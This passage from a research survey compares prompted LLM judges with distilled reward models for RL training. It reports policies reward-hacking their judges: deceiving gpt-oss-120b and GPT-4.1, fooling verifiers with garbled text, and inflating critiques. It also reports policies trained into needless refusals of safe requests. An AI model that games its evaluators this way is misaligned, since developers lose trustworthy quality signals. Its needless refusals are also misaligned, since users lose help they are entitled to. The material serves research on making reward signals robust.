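The same policy's exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in its training. The policy, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which are mostly about software and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1%. The other two policies did worse on the benchmark, so the exploit may depend on the policy's starting point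 as well as on the judge.

The gold-standard judge's original instructions told it to give very low marks to responses written to win a high score, because the researchers had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs. They then added rules aimed at this particular exploit, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it. Guo and colleagues had needed only one extra sentence to stop their policy from inventing grateful users, but that trick was much cruder.

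### Why the reasoning judges lasted longer

The researchers varied the judges to find out why some led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The table summarizes the results, but a high score in the last column does not mean the responses were good.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Scores from gpt-oss-120b during policy training |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | Rise, then collapse, generally later with larger judges |
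| Reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, 1.7 billion | Higher peak than without reasoning, then a less severe decline |
| Reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, 4 and 8 billion | Keep rising, partly or wholly through deception |
| Reasoning learned only through GRPO, 4 and 8 billion | Reward hacking like that with no reasoning |
| Short copied reasoning, 8 billion | More severe reward hacking than with medium-length reasoning |
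| Medium-length copied reasoning, 8 billion | Better than with short reasoning, but worse on average than with long |
| Untuned Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | Improve only a little |

Judges that had learned to reason only by being rewarded for correct scores failed much like those that didn't reason at all. The judges that held up had at least 4 billion parameters and had been trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's long written reasoning.

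Those judges may have lasted because they applied the same criteria as gpt-oss-120b, so a response had to satisfy both. But a close copy may also share the original's weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit the copy will then exploit the original too, and gpt-oss-120b's scores will keep rising when they should reveal the problem. Such an exploit is harder to catch than a crude one that gpt-oss-120b detects.

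The pattern was the same when the judges compared pairs of responses. Scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed for the policy trained with a Qwen3 8B judge that didn't reason. The policy trained with a reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again with responses that deceived GPT-4.1.

The untuned Qwen3 4B is the only ordinary prompted judge in this experiment. The rewards it gave its policies rose quickly, but the policies improved little according to gpt-oss-120b. This is a poor test of prompted judges in general, since a developer querying a judge directly would choose a stronger one if possible.

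The experiment doesn't compare the two designs either. It compares small judges, all of which were trained on gpt-oss-120b's labels except the untuned one. The trained judges that didn't reason come close to distilled reward models but lack their usual scoring layer. The researchers also never used gpt-oss-120b itself as the reward. It gave the deceptive responses high scores, so it would have reinforced them if a policy had produced them during training. But a policy trained directly against it might have taken much longer to find them.

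### Training against prompted judges

Three studies from 2026 train policies against judges that were not fine-tuned for judging. All three use mathematics problems, so the researchers can check the policy's answers against a key that the judge does not see.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school problems with GRPO. Given a problem and a solution, the judge was asked whether the solution was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table shows the results for incorrect solutions from the policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

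| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps until 30% of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 17 |

The last column adjusts for the judges' different initial rates of accepting wrong answers. Qwen2.5 7B accepted 16% at first, so its rate could rise by at most 84 points, and 30% of that increase would bring it to about 41%.

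In all three families, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers in the end. But size was a poor predictor across families. OLMo 2 7B did about as badly as Qwen2.5 3B, and much worse than Qwen2.5 7B. Developers who choose a judge by size alone could therefore end up with one that is easy to fool.

None of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points. With OLMo 2 1B as judge, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% after 150 steps, while the judge accepted all of its answers. The larger, 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers instead, which suggests that the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even then.

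The exploits in these runs were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, rather than strange text aimed at the judge. The policies learned to write the kinds of wrong answer that the judge would have accepted from the start.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report a similar problem at Google DeepMind with much stronger models. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. Accuracy on hard competition-style problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. Using eight votes couldn't remove the judge's systematic errors. An even weaker judge failed sooner.

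Accuracy peaked below the 77.3% that the policy reached when the reward came from an answer key, but the decline after the peak may matter more in practice. Without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the policy as a critic that argues the solution is wrong. When the judge could read the critique, it stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and largely held. At first, though, the critic could manipulate the judge as easily as the solution writer could. The critic won nearly every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words.

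In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the policy judged its own answers, and DPO trained it to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, Qwen3 4B accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, although only about 20% were correct both before and after training. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning before it answered.

That choice matters because it left so many wrong answers for the policy to make convincing. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the true accuracy by

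$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the policy could reason and got 84% of answers right before training, the gap was 9 points. An exploitable judge may therefore do less damage on tasks the policy already does well.

Using several judges didn't stop wrong answers from getting through. A panel of models from three families that accepted an answer only if all of them agreed passed 55% of the policy's wrong answers after training, up from 44%. Qwen3 14B, a larger judge than the one that trained the policy, passed 77%, up from 57%. Wang found less overlap in the wrong answers that fooled different judges. Those that fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge rarely fooled Llama 3.2 3B, while those that fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges fooled Llama somewhat more often.

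Zhou found an effective defence. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was just told to rework the problem. The defence works only on tasks where two answers either match or don't, so it wouldn't help with judging a summary or a letter.

### Prompted and fine-tuned verifiers on the same task

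Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to a side-by-side comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics using a program that checked answers against a key. When the program rejected an answer, a language model rechecked it, because programs often fail to recognize a correct answer in an unusual form.

With an off-the-shelf reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters as this second checker, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the checker for the task, and it became more accurate, recognizing 62% of the correct answers that the program had missed, up from 49%. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned checker, a weakness the accuracy test had not revealed, and averaged 55.6% at best.

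Fine-tuning on ordinary answers may teach a model shortcuts that work for those answers and fail for others. If this happens when developers train a judge or a reward model on a judge's labels, the training itself could introduce weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues also tested checkers by adding meaningless content, such as blank characters or garbled text, to wrong answers. Checkers that wrote out their reasoning were easily fooled, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Those that gave a verdict directly were notably harder to fool, and a policy trained with one of them showed no reward hacking.

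This looks like the reverse of the result with gpt-oss-120b's students, where the judges that reasoned lasted longer. The difference may come from the tasks. Huang and colleagues' checkers could see the correct answer and only had to compare it with the policy's, which takes little reasoning. A checker that reasons at length on such a task may give misleading text more chances to affect its verdict. Judging an open-ended response is harder, so the benefits of reasoning may outweigh that risk.

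### Errors that carry over to new questions

A judge's errors can also harm a policy that doesn't exploit them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which errors affect a policy's answers to questions outside its training set. In 814 training runs, they taught Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5.

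A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly carry over from training questions to new ones. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which shows that the policy had learned that judge's mistakes. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The judge's knowledge hardly carried over either. Even with an answer key or a much stronger judge, training corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training without outside knowledge.

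A judge's errors did affect Llama's answers to new questions when they covered a whole kind of question. Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and it could answer 12 of them correctly. A strict version of the Qwen3.5 9B judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals in new questions that it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

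The judge rejected these capitals even though it rated them as probably correct. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but Yue and Vance had raised its threshold to 98%, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They raised it because the policy never learned to abstain when the judge was lenient.

To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 known capitals. Llama refused 31% of questions about unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12. The reward for abstaining may explain why rejecting only four raised refusals so much. If the grader also rejected the five wrong answers, it accepted 8 of 17 answers about former capitals, or 47%. At that rate, answering earned slightly less on average than the 0.5 for saying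 "I don't know".

The problem was worse with a strict threshold but also occurred without one. At a threshold that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, two of the four judges still led Llama to refuse about 40% of the questions about former capitals that it could previously answer correctly. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they mostly rejected the same answers. The loss didn't show in the policy's accuracy or overall abstention rate, because the judge mainly changed which questions the policy refused.

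Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, so such doubts may spread differently when policies write longer responses. They also did not train a distilled reward model. Such a model might average out the judge's isolated mistakes, but those did little harm on new questions. It probably would not average out a consistent doubt about one kind of question, so distillation seems unlikely to protect a policy from the errors that mattered most here.

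### Small scorers and persuadable judges

One argument against distilled reward models is that they are usually much smaller than the judge that labelled their data, and small scorers have more errors for a policy to find. The evidence that size matters is fairly consistent. Larger scorers failed later or less badly in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, in those with gpt-oss-120b's students, and within each of Wang's three families of prompted judges. A small reward model would therefore probably fail sooner than the large judge it learned from.

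A developer who can't afford a large judge would have to query a small one. Wang's small judges failed within a few dozen steps, and nothing in these studies suggests that a small prompted judge lasts longer than a reward model of the same size. The effect of size is therefore a reason to use a large scorer, whether it is a prompted judge or a reward model.

The argument against prompted judges is that a response can mislead them with claims of correctness, self-praise or text that imitates instructions. A reward model reads the same text but writes nothing before it scores, so there is no written reasoning for the response to lead astray. The cases where gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 were deceived, the results with garbled text and the over-long critiques all support this argument.

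Reward models can also learn to prefer empty phrases. Bai and colleagues' preference model rewarded stock reassurances. The student models that scored without reasoning gave the highest scores to responses that gpt-oss-120b scored very low. Deceptive responses may be unlike anything in a reward model's training data, so its scores for them are hard to predict.

Both arguments could be right, because they concern different stages of training. A small reward model may fail early, in ways that a stronger judge can detect. A large prompted judge may last much longer and then fail because of a flaw that other large judges share. If so, developers who query a large judge could train usefully for more steps, but they would need people or an answer key to detect when training had stopped helping.

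None of these experiments trains one policy against a strong prompted judge and another against a reward model distilled from it. The controlled experiment proposed earlier for comparing policy quality includes both of these runs and one against a small reward model. To separate the effects of size and persuasion, researchers would need to add a small judge trained on the same labels as the small reward model but still giving its verdict as text. If size matters more, the two small scorers should fail at about the same point and the two large ones later. If persuasion matters more, the judges that respond in text should fail sooner than the reward models of the same size.

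The researchers should measure quality with an answer key that no scorer sees, or with human raters, because the same deception might also raise another language model's scores. They should also score each policy's responses from late in training with all the other scorers, to find out which exploits work on them too. They should train for well over 1,000 steps, because the deception of gpt-oss-120b took hold only after 700 to 1,000. A 100-step run, like the one in which *Calibrated Decision Rewards* found no sign of reward hacking, would have ended too early to show it.

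## Changing the objective by rewriting the judge's instructions

Developers often change their minds about what a policy should do, for example when they discover an exploit, adopt a new safety rule or hear from users that the answers are too long. Guo and colleagues argue that with a prompted judge, developers only need to edit the prompt, whereas a reward model trained on human labels needs new labels and retraining.

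The contrast is weaker for a distilled reward model, because the judge can relabel the old pairs with an edited prompt, which takes compute but no human annotators.

### One change in each design

Suppose the developers of the summarizer in the flatmates example decide that a summary must not take sides in a quarrel. The table lists what they would have to do in each design.

| Step | Prompted judge | Distilled reward model |
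|---|---|---|
| Write the new rule into the judge's prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Check the new prompt on examples with known answers | Yes | Yes |
| Find or generate pairs in which only one summary takes sides | A few, for the check | Many |
| Label the pairs with the new prompt | No | Yes |
| Retrain and test the reward model | No | Yes |
| Train the policy again | Yes | Yes |
| Look for side effects in the policy's responses | Yes | Yes |

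Both designs require retraining the policy when the judge's instructions change. Guo and colleagues saw a policy's behaviour change after about 2,000 training steps and 256,000 sampled pairs, or 512,000 queries if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Relabelling the 92,000 pairs in Lee and colleagues' summarization data the same way would take 184,000 queries. Asking the judge during training therefore involves fewer stages, but not necessarily fewer queries.

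Finding the right pairs may be the hardest extra step in training the reward model. If only 1% of the 92,000 old pairs contain one summary that takes sides and one that doesn't, just 920 pairs carry information about the new rule. The reward model might learn the rule badly even if the judge labels all of them correctly.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a failure of this kind at OpenAI. They trained a reward model on human labels that followed detailed safety guidelines, and the policy trained with it refused every safe request in their test set. The annotators had followed the instructions, but only a third of the examples for safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety examples had this effect even though they made up only 1% of the reward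 model's training data. The researchers then added a refusal to every example for a safe request and trained a second reward model to fix the problem.

People supplied those labels, but a judge's labels would have left the same gap because the examples were missing. A prompted judge doesn't depend on such examples, so if the policy refuses a safe request during training, the judge can mark that refusal down at once.

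### The response-length experiment

Guo and colleagues tested their claim by training three policies for helpfulness with OAIF, changing only the judge's prompt. The table shows the average length of the responses and the quality scores, from 1 to 5, that human raters gave them.

| Judge's instructions | Average length | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | About 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Helpful and short | About 90 tokens | 3.72 |
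| Helpful and very short | About 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| None (starting model) | | 3.19 |

Editing the judge's instructions shortened the responses, and developers could control by how much. But the policy with 90-token responses kept only about 60% of the improvement over the starting model, and the one with 40-token responses kept about 8%. Some of this loss may reflect the raters' preference for longer answers.

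The loss of quality under the "short" prompt is surprising because that prompt differed from the ordinary one mainly by one added sentence, which told the judge to prefer the shorter response when two were similar in quality. If the judge had applied this tie-breaker strictly, quality should have fallen only slightly. Either the judge treated many pairs as similar when the raters would have seen a difference, or the mention of length also influenced its other verdicts. The "very short" prompt made brevity part of the goal throughout, so a larger loss there is unsurprising.

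Length is also among the easiest qualities to judge. A judge can tell which of two responses is shorter without understanding either, and a program can count the tokens. Developers with a distilled reward model could subtract a small penalty from its score for each token, without any new labels. The experiment shows that the policy responds to the judge's prompt, but it provides little evidence about objectives that are hard to recognize.

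Guo and colleagues expect the method to extend to qualities such as impartiality, which they did not test. They wrote a separate prompt for harmlessness that put it ahead of helpfulness, and the resulting policy did well. But they didn't train a second policy on the same requests without that instruction, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed. A test for impartiality would need policies trained on the same requests with and without an instruction to favor it, and raters who score impartiality separately from other qualities.

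### Teaching a requirement that the reward omits

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tried a harder change on LunarLander, a simulated control task in which a policy fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. The policy is a small neural network, not a language model. Yu added the requirement that the lander finish on the left half of the pad. The simulation's hand-written reward doesn't depend on which half it lands on.

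The prompt for the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, stated the goal and the new requirement in plain English. Eight attempts started from the same position, and every 20 steps the judge ranked text descriptions of how the unfinished attempts had continued. The policy learned only from these rankings.

Before training, Yu checked whether the judge applied the requirement correctly. It chose the landing on the left in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. Training then failed, with every episode in all five runs ending in a crash.

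The check had covered the wrong comparisons, because an untrained policy crashes nearly every time and the judge mostly had to rank pairs of crashes. If 98% of early episodes end in a crash, 96% of pairs contain two crashes and only 0.04% contain two landings. The descriptions also left out the lander's speed and whether its legs touched the ground, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

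Yu added those details and trained five more policies. The table compares the results at the end of training with results from two other sources of reward. The comparisons in the second row came from a formula that included the new requirement.

| Source of the reward | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, excluding crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Comparisons from the formula | 92% | 2% | 80% |
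| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | |
| Judge, revised descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

All five policies learned the requirement, so training with a judge can add a behavior that the existing reward omits. But the policies landed in only 27% of episodes, with large differences between runs, and ran out of time in 43%. Yu had predicted nearly the reverse, with at least 85% landing and 70–75% finishing on the left.

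Yu blames the low landing rate on the judge's errors early in training. The revised descriptions raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes only from 74% to 78%, and its accuracy on crashes of nearly equal quality stayed close to chance. The wording of the goal may also have contributed. In a separate test, Yu found that many landers officially counted as out of time were standing on both legs with their engines still firing slightly. The simulation withholds its landing bonus in that case, but the judge's instructions didn't mention this rule. Some of the 43% may therefore have met the goal as Yu had worded it.

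A developer who edits a judge's prompt should test it on the policy's responses from before training, as well as on clear examples of the new quality. Suppose the new instruction rewards accurate citations, and a test on clear examples shows that the judge reliably tells good citations from bad ones. If the starting policy never cites anything, the judge will at first be comparing answers without citations, which that test didn't cover. The developer should also check whether the judge has the information it needs. The edit that fixed Yu's experiment changed the information available to the judge while keeping the same goal.

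### Reward models that read principles

Developers can also give a reward model written instructions. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained one that reads a list of principles along with the prompt and the response, and outputs a single number. It is a distilled reward model with the principles as one extra input, so a developer can edit them without collecting new labels.

The reward model had to learn from its training data that the better response depends on the principles. Sun and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of responses under one principle at a time. For each training example, they drew several principles at random, reversed some of them, and took the label from the principle that produced the strongest preference. If conciseness favours response A by 0.4 and honesty favours response B by 1.5, the label is B. If the honesty principle is reversed, the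 same two responses get the label A, so the reward model can only predict both labels by reading the principles.

During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues noticed that the policy had started praising its own answers. They added a principle against commenting on one's own response and kept the same reward model. To test such fixes, they took pairs from a public dataset and added a sentence of self-praise, apparently to the worse response. The table shows what percentage of pairs each scorer ranked correctly. The prompted judge is their assistant model before reinforcement learning.

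| Scorer and instructions | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| Reward model, principles against self-praise and similar tricks | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Reward model that reads no principles | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Prompted judge, asked which is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
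| Prompted judge, asked which is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |

Changing the principles raised accuracy on the self-praise test from 17.3% to 89.8% and lowered it on ordinary helpfulness pairs by 2.3 points. The new accuracy is higher than the model's accuracy without the added sentence of praise, so the praise must have become a clue to the worse response. The test therefore shows that the reward model followed the rule, but doesn't show that it got better at judging answers.

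The reward model also beat the prompted judge on both helpfulness (72.1% to 68.4%) and harmlessness (71.2% to 54.3%). This is strong evidence against the claim that only a judge can take new instructions, but the comparison favours the reward model, whose training included 160,000 human preferences from the dataset used for the test. Sun and colleagues also didn't give the prompted judge the rule against self-praise, which might have helped it as much as it helped the reward model.

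The policies changed much less than the reward model's rankings. Sun and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 2 70B with principles for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about each quality. Accuracy on the intended quality rose by only 2 or 3 points. The starting model already scored 90% or more on two of the three, and training lasted just 20 to 50 steps, which left little room for a larger effect. In another run, they removed the safety principles to reduce needless refusals by Llama 2 Chat. They reported a slightly higher score on a general chat benchmark, from 6.88 to 6.95, but did not report the number of refusals, so it is unclear whether the edit reduced needless ones.

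Later work has moved toward models that write out an evaluation. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a model that reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, then produces reasoning, scores and a ranking. Its developers trained it with GRPO on responses ranked under stated principles, aiming for it to follow principles it had not seen in training as well. Such a model is a trained judge by the definition used here. Its instructions can still be rewritten, but it has to generate text for every response it scores.

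### Adding rules to an existing reward model

Mu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and add a second score to it. They break a safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or uses judgmental language. A language model, which they call the grader, gives the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of response $c$ to prompt $p$. The total reward is

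$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness. Some of the features are combinations of statements, but they enter the sum in the same way.

The weights $w_i$ come from synthetic examples ranked according to the safety policy. For each pair in which response $a$ should beat response $b$, the loss is

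$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big),$$

which is zero once $a$ leads by at least one point. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that complies and 0.5 to a polite refusal. The grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the first and 0.02 for the second. With that statement alone, the refusal leads by a full point when

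$$0.5+0.02\,w\;\ge\;1+2.0+0.95\,w,$$

so the weight has to be about −2.7 or lower. If the developers later decide that the request is acceptable, they rank the two responses the other way round and fit again. The reward model already prefers the helpful answer by 1.5 points, so a weight of zero would do. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

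In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the added rules gave a better balance than human safety labels did.

| Source of the reward | Responses free of disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model alone | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Reward model with human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness reward model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The approach also worked with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had made the policy refuse too often. Adding the rules improved safety and reduced needless refusals by 10%, without relabelling the old data. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what developers face when a guideline changes.

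However, the grader is itself a prompted judge that reads every response to a safety-related prompt during training. The experiments thus show that developers can keep an old reward model and change part of the objective by adding a judge. Mu and colleagues also had to refine the grader's prompts by hand, using 518 responses they had labelled themselves. They ran each prompt on these responses, studied the mistakes and revised the wording, often several times. They expect the method to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where good work doesn't break down easily into explicit rules.

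### Side effects and sensitivity to wording

An edit to the judge's instructions can change behaviour that it doesn't mention. In Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the policies trained with helpfulness or harmlessness principles both fell from 88% to 77% on a category of other questions, much more than any gain on the intended quality. Training for harmlessness also lowered the helpfulness score by 4 points. The honesty principles caused no such drop. Sun and colleagues warn that principles can conflict and give unexpected results.

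An instruction's weight matters as much as its content. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, the policies generally refused more safe requests, although some became safer. A prompted judge has no visible weights, so a developer who writes that harmlessness has priority over helpfulness doesn't specify how much helpfulness to give up. That tradeoff depends on the judge, and the developer can learn it only from the judge's verdicts or the trained policy.

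It's hard to predict how a change in wording will affect a judge. In an extreme case, Yuan and colleagues' two versions of a five-point scale gave very different accuracies on the same model. Yu found a smaller but clear effect from the form of the question. With the same goal and descriptions, two Gemini judges were 8 and 10 points more accurate when they compared two landings than when they scored each one. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite for judges of text, so developers can't assume that one format is always better. Yu also corrected a description that had called landers standing on the ground "still flying", but accuracy didn't measurably change.

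Asking a model to write its own instructions does not reliably solve this problem. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek tested two general language models on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench and found that principles the models wrote for themselves barely helped. When they instead supplied principles written by GPT-4o, keeping only those that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for the other. That filter required the correct answers, so developers without labelled examples couldn't apply it.

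The same instructions can also work with one judge and fail with another. Mu and colleagues measured how accurately graders of four sizes assessed the statements in their rules, and average accuracy ranged from 43.8% for the smallest to 93.6% for the largest. Policies trained with the smaller graders refused more safe requests. Developers who move to a cheaper judge therefore need to retest their prompts, even unchanged ones.

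Rewriting the judge's instructions fails to fix some problems. Researchers added rules to stop policies from deceiving gpt-oss-120b, but the rules did not work, even though they described the trick the policies used.

### Comparing results across prompt versions

Rewards from two versions of a judge prompt are not on the same scale. A stricter prompt lowers every response's score, so a new policy can score lower than the old one even if its responses are better. The table shows invented average scores for two policies under both versions.

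| Policy | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the old instructions | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Trained with the new instructions | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The training logs would show only 7.4 for the first run and 6.9 for the second, which looks like a decline. Rescoring both policies shows that the new policy gained 0.8 points on the new objective and lost 0.3 on the old one. Developers can make this comparison later only if they keep the old prompt, the judge that ran it and a sample of each policy's responses.

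Editing the judge's prompt in the middle of a run can also disturb training. In d-RLAIF, the second network's predictions would still reflect the old prompt. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.30 for a summary that would have received 0.36, and a stricter prompt lowers all rewards by 0.10. The summary now receives 0.26, so training discourages it until the network adjusts, even though the summary is still better than average. GRPO is unaffected by constant shifts in reward, so it avoids this particular problem if the judge scores every response in a group with the same version of the prompt.

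Both designs need an evaluation that stays the same when the objective changes. Guo and colleagues left the sentence about imaginary users out of the prompt they used to evaluate helpfulness, so their edit to the training prompt didn't alter the measure of success. Retraining a distilled reward model produces a new scale, just as editing a judge's prompt does. But retraining leaves a new set of weights, while a developer can edit a prompt without anyone recording it.

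## What each design costs

Most of the cost of distilling a reward model comes before policy training, while querying a prompted judge adds a cost for every response the policy writes. Which design is cheaper depends on how many responses need a score and how much less the reward model costs per response than the judge.

### The break-even point

Let $F$ be the cost of labelling the pairs and training the reward model, and $n$ the number of responses that need a score in one training run. A score costs $c_J$ from the judge and $c_R$ from the reward model. After $k$ runs, distillation has cost $F+k\,n\,c_R$ and direct querying $k\,n\,c_J$. The two are equal at

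$$k^*=\frac{F}{n\,(c_J-c_R)}.$$

In the simplest case, both designs use the same judge and the cost of training and running the reward model is small enough to ignore, so only the number of judge calls matters. In Lee and colleagues' summarization setup, labelling takes 184,000 calls and scoring every summary in one run takes about 935,000. That gives $k^*\approx0.20$, so distillation breaks even about a fifth of the way through the first run.

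The result is similar for OAIF. With the 128 pairs per step that Guo and colleagues used, a run of 2,000 steps takes 512,000 calls, and a run of 12,000 steps takes about 3.1 million. The 184,000 calls that would label the summarization data are enough for only 719 steps.

Developers can therefore refresh a stale reward model and still make fewer judge calls than direct querying would need. In Lee and colleagues' setup, they could relabel a dataset of the original size about five times per run before reaching the same number of calls.

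Distillation loses this advantage when the judge is as cheap to run as the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' same-size comparison, both scorers were versions of PaLM 2 XS, and the judge's score came from its token probabilities, so it generated no text. Each scorer needed only one pass over the summary, so the two should have cost about the same. As $c_J-c_R$ approaches zero, $k^*$ grows without limit, and the savings never cover the cost of the labels.

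### Labels and judge calls at list prices

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost about $0.06, less than a tenth of their estimate for a human label. At that price, 92,000 labels would cost about $5,500. Prices have since fallen. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) gives OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.4 as $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

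If the instructions, the post and the summaries total 800 tokens, and the judge gives 60 tokens of reasoning and its verdict in one reply, a call costs $0.0029. A label that requires judging the summaries in both orders costs about $0.006, a tenth of the 2023 price. The table applies these prices to replies of three lengths. It assumes an 800-token prompt throughout, although a prompt with only one summary would be shorter.

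| Length of the judge's reply | Labelling 92,000 pairs (184,000 calls) | OAIF for 2,000 steps (512,000 calls) | Scoring every summary in one run (935,000 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | $370 | $1,030 | $1,880 |
| 60 tokens | $530 | $1,480 | $2,710 |
| 982 tokens | $3,080 | $8,570 | $15,640 |

Developers who query a judge directly often choose a smaller one than they would use for labelling, which can make querying cheaper than distillation. GPT-5.4 nano costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, so a run of 935,000 calls with 60-token replies costs about $220. The labels from the full GPT-5.4 cost $530, as much as 2.4 of those runs, so a developer who plans only one or two would pay less by querying the small judge, even if the reward model itself costs nothing. The small judge may produce a worse policy, however, since Guo and colleagues' smallest judge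 did worse than a reward model trained on the largest judge's labels.

In practice, $k$ is rarely 1, because it includes abandoned runs and those that only test a setting.

### How comparisons and rubrics multiply the calls

Comparing every pair among $G$ responses takes $G(G-1)/2$ calls in one order, so the cost of pairwise judging grows much faster than the group.

| Responses per prompt | Pointwise calls | Comparisons in one order | Comparisons in both orders |
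|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

OAIF avoids this growth because it samples only two responses per prompt. Judging them in both orders takes two calls, the same number as scoring each response once. GRPO needs larger groups. For a group of eight, comparing every pair takes 3.5 times as many calls as scoring each response once, or seven times as many in both orders, and the judge has to read two responses in each call. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware. Its pairwise experiments were kept small for this reason.

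Rubrics also multiply the number of calls. In Grad2Reward, Zhang and colleagues ask the judge about one criterion at a time, so eight responses and ten criteria take 80 calls. The judge answers each call with a single token, "True" or "False", which limits the compute needed. Calls about the same response also share most of their text, so if the criterion comes last in the prompt, a server can process the shared part once and reuse the result.

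### The compute behind a reasoning judge

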